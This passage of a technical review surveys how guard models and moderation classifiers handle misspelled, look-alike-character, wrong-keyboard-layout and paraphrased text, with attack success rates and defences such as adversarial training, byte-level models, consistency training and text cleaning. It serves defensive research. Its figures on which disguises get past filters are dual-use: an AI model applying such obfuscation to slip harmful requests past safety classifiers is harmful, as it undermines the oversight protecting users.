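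Juarez, Abdukhamidov and colleagues, in *Analyzing Adversarial Strategies and Countermeasures for Cyberbullying Detection*, tested how easily disguised spelling can change the output of classifiers that detect online bullying. They replaced letters with look-alikes in the most influential words, stopping when the classification changed or they had tried all of those words. On tweets, this succeeded 42% of the time against a GRU, a small neural network that processes words in order, and 10% of the time against CyberBERT, a version of BERT fine-tuned for the task. On conversations from the video site Vine, the rates were 39% and 8%. CyberBERT processes at most 30 tokens, enough for a typical tweet but only the beginning of a Vine conversation, so the 8% may overstate its robustness.

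In their summary, Juarez and colleagues credit adversarial training with improving robustness but give no figures. Huang and colleagues trained their Chinese spam filter on extra disguised messages, which cut its misses by more than a quarter with almost no change in false alarms. The nearest measurement for ordinary typing errors comes from *Latent Undertow*, where a retrained probe detected 93.8% to 98.0% of malicious messages when tested on one familiar kind of error at a time.

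### When the errors differ from the training data

Oblakov and colleagues found by accident that this kind of training can fail when the test text is garbled slightly differently. If somebody types Russian with the keyboard set to English, "привет" ("hello") comes out as "ghbdtn". They trained an early version of their guard model on text like this, but it still missed 67.5% of harmful requests in the test for this error. The program that made the training examples turned five Cyrillic letters into punctuation marks, while the program that made the test left them unchanged.

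After the team made the two programs agree and adjusted the mix of altered examples, the miss rate fell to 12.5%. Other differences between the two versions of the model may explain part of the improvement. On a standard Russian keyboard, those five letters share keys with punctuation marks, so the test was less realistic than the original training examples, and the 12.5% may not apply to real typing.

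The final model also flagged 26% of harmless requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout, compared with 5% of the same requests in clean text. It did so even though the team had altered both harmful and harmless training examples, which should discourage a model from treating odd spelling as harmful in itself, a mistake Granite Guardian may have made.

Training can also fail on a disguise that developers know about. In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), a competition to detect machine-written text, the two best teams detected 97.7% of it despite various alterations. Look-alike characters were the hardest alteration, and the detection rate for them was 49.2%, apparently an average across the entries. The teams had the program that produced the look-alikes, but the organisers concluded that models still have difficulty with them unless software cleans the text first.

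In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025), a classifier trained and tested on disguised Korean text was wrong on 27% of texts with changes based on pronunciation, 35% of those with altered spacing or syllables, and 36% of those with inserted symbols and emojis. These figures include any mistakes the classifier would have made without the disguises.

A developer can test whether a gain carries over to new kinds of error by leaving one kind out of training and then testing the classifier on it. The misspelled test set in *PL-Guard* (2025), a Polish benchmark for guard models, would need some changes for this purpose. Its 900 texts each contain 1 to 20 random errors, including typos, scanning errors and altered accents. Because a text can contain several kinds, a developer cannot tell from an overall score which kind caused the misses.

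### Reading letters instead of tokens

A classifier that reads characters or bytes receives the same six letters for "doctro" as for "doctor", with two swapped. Some evidence suggests that smaller units help. Altıntaş and colleagues found that language models whose tokenisers keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to typos than those whose tokenisers use smaller pieces.

Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, applied the idea to Google's filter for abusive comments. Their classifier learns how to group bytes instead of using a fixed vocabulary. At each position, it considers blocks of one, two, three and four bytes and combines their vectors:

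*x* = *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + *p*₃*x*₃ + *p*₄*x*₄.

Here *x*₁ to *x*₄ represent the blocks, and the weights *p*₁ to *p*₄ add up to 1. The model calculates the weights from the text, so it can rely on longer blocks in one place and single letters in another. It then merges neighbouring positions to halve the length of the sequence.

The team tested the byte-level classifier, the older Perspective model and two token-based models on English comments in which a program had altered up to half of the letters. The program replaced letters with similar-looking characters, for example "a" with "4" or "@", and could also drop a vowel or replace it with an asterisk. None of the classifiers had special training for this. All of them got worse as the program altered more letters, but the byte-level one did better than the other three at every level of alteration.

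After the team trained both classifiers on comments with 30% of the letters replaced, the byte-level classifier had a modest advantage over mT5-small, a token-based model. Its AUC returned to its clean-text level of 0.860, while mT5-small reached 0.845, 0.021 below its own clean-text result. This was also both models' first training on the collection of comments used in the test, so some of the recovery may come from exposure to that collection rather than to replaced letters. Lees and colleagues did not test ordinary typos separately.

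Classifiers that read letters are not necessarily more robust than those that read words. Juarez and colleagues compared two versions of five simple detectors, one that counts words and one that counts short sequences of letters. The second version might handle misspellings better because "doctro" still shares "doc" and "oct" with "doctor". The table shows F1 on unaltered tweets and how often look-alike letters changed the classification.

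| Detector | F1, words | Attack success, words | F1, letters | Attack success, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.76 | 19% | 0.73 | 35% |
| Support vector machine | 0.75 | 18% | 0.43 | 28% |
| Random forest | 0.44 | 19% | 0.34 | 13% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.48 | 32% | 0.44 | 31% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.21 | 32% | 0.38 | 32% |

The two best word-based detectors became easier to fool when they used letters instead of words. Only the random forest became clearly harder to fool, and it was already a poor detector. Moffett and Dhingra's repair model is another reason for caution, because it reads bytes but still did poorly on typos when trained only on other kinds of changes.

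Reading bytes also takes more computation. "Can the doctor see me on Monday?" has 32 bytes but typically eight tokens. The classifier by Lees and colleagues halves the byte sequence, which still leaves 16 positions to process. The team limited the computation by using a small model. In a load test, a version with 102 million parameters had a median delay of 45 milliseconds while handling 1,000 requests a second on one specialised chip.

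Jigsaw deployed a larger version in December 2021 for ten new languages and left the existing languages, including English, on their older models. The *HateCheck* results for Perspective predate this change. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will close on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help customers move to another service.

*Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) describes a general-purpose byte-level language model that scored 99.9% on two spelling tasks, well ahead of Llama 3, although Llama 3.1 had 16 times as much training data. Good spelling should help a model recognise misspelled words, but spelling tasks do not measure how well a byte-level guard model would detect harmful requests.

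### Training for the same verdict on different wordings

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, trained guard models to give consistent scores to different wordings of the same text. They tested paraphrases of chatbot answers, not misspelled prompts. In one of their examples, a guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 98% probability of being safe, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 41%.

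They had a language model paraphrase each answer, and the guard model scored every version. If the scores are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ and the target for the group is *t*, the training reduces

(|*p*₁ − *t*| + … + |*p*ₙ − *t*|) / *n*,

the average distance from the target. The target comes from the guard model's own scores, so nobody has to label the answers.

A few high scores can pull up the mean and make a doubtful answer look safe. Instead of using the mean as the target, Pinneri and Louizos convert the scores to log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and measure how lopsided they are. They choose a target near the 25th percentile if there is a tail of high scores, near the 75th if there is a tail of low scores, and near the 40th otherwise. For example, if five wordings score 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95, the mean is 0.56, which counts as safe, while the 25th percentile is 0.35, which counts as unsafe.

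In the experiments, using the mean produced few changes of verdict but reduced accuracy, because it pushed scores towards "safe". Consistency alone doesn't make a model useful as a filter, since a model that labels everything safe is perfectly consistent.

To measure consistency, the researchers counted how often at least one paraphrase changed the verdict on an answer, separately for answers the model rated clearly unsafe, uncertain or clearly safe. Their overall rate is the unweighted average of the three groups' rates. The table also applies that average to their results for styles absent from training, such as legal language and pirate talk.

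| Guard model | Familiar styles, before | Familiar styles, after | New styles, before | New styles, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 49.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% | 18.2% | 63.1% | 42.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 35.9% | 38.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4% | 15.2% | 54.9% | 41.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 45.5% | 26.0% |
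| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 52.3% | 30.5% |

After training, every model became more consistent on familiar styles. On new styles, five of the six improved, mostly by less than on familiar ones, and the larger Granite model got slightly worse. For three models, the number of clearly safe answers that became unsafe when the text was paraphrased in a new style also rose, which would mean more false alarms.

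The averages overstate how often an ordinary answer is affected. Before training, verdicts changed on fewer than 1% of clearly safe answers in familiar styles, but the averages give this group no more weight than the two less stable groups.

The answers are also grouped by score, so an answer can change groups when its score changes. Pinneri and Louizos tried temperature scaling, which makes all scores more or less extreme without moving any across the 50% line, so no verdict changes. The rate for uncertain answers still fell from 50% to 3% in ShieldGemma. Training also moves answers between groups, so part of the improvement in the table may come from that movement.

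Accuracy on a separate safety test rose by one to three percentage points in five models and barely changed in the sixth. The gain is useful, but the larger ShieldGemma model reached only 49% accuracy, so consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

Some of the paraphrases also changed the meaning. "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", which lets authorised people in. Adding typos usually wouldn't change the meaning, so the same training could work well with misspelled copies of a prompt. But Pinneri and Louizos did not try this, and the uneven results on new styles are a reason to test it on types of error left out of the training.

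### Filters as capable as the model they protect

If misspelled requests get past the classifier because it is weaker than the chatbot, an operator could build the classifier from the chatbot's own model. For example, OpenAI fine-tuned its open gpt-oss models, which have 20 and 120 billion parameters, to make the gpt-oss-safeguard models, so an operator who serves gpt-oss could use a filter with the same underlying model.

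Some newer guard models can also write out their reasoning, which could help them work out what a misspelled prompt means before judging it. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes one such model, with 8 billion parameters, from the software company ServiceNow. Its developers added typos to the training data and replaced letters with digits, but only a test on misspelled prompts can show how much that helped.

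A direct test of matched ability would run the same misspelled prompts through a chatbot, a guard model built from it and a smaller guard model. None of the studies discussed so far did this, and the closest evidence suggests that matching the guard model to the chatbot would not be enough. The probes in *Latent Undertow* read the language model's own activations, yet light errors still made the last-token probe miss many more malicious messages.

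A model also needs to learn what to flag. Oblakov and colleagues built their guard from a small language model that, before fine-tuning, missed 93% of harmful requests in their Russian test. The finished guard missed 11%, although the team had also changed the instructions. In the team's comparison, YuFeng-XGuard-Reason 8B, a guard model designed to explain risks, missed roughly twice as large a share of harmful requests when they were altered. It typically answered in 72 milliseconds, less than half as long as Qwen3Guard 8B took, so it probably did not reason at length before answering.

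### Compared with cleaning the text

Training on misspelled copies barely slows a classifier when it runs, whereas a separate restoration step more than doubled the delay in the tests by Huang and colleagues. Consistency training should not slow the classifier either, because it uses the paraphrases only during training. However, a developer may have to retrain the classifier when a new disguise appears, while an operator who uses character folding can add a line to a table.

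In the same tests, restoring the text reduced false alarms much more than adding extra training examples did. A model that learned to restore text during training matched that reduction without the delay. Oblakov and colleagues also found that using altered training examples alone left a trade-off between misses and false alarms.

The better method for unfamiliar errors depends on the kind of error. Folding reverses every look-alike in its table, even if the classifier has never seen it, and look-alikes were the hardest alteration for the competition entries to learn. Folding does not correct ordinary typos, and dictionary repair leaves many of them uncorrected, so training on varied typos is a reasonable complement to folding.

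An operator who combines training on misspelled text with cleaning incoming text has to decide whether to clean the training data too. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a detector of machine-written text, was first trained and run on cleaned text. The cleaning replaced look-alike characters, simplified punctuation, and removed accents and invisible characters. Its developers later found that cleaning the training data removed the altered examples from which the detector could learn, so they now train on the original text and clean only incoming text. A moderation classifier might benefit from this too, but its developer would have to confirm that a model trained on uncleaned text still works well on cleaned messages.
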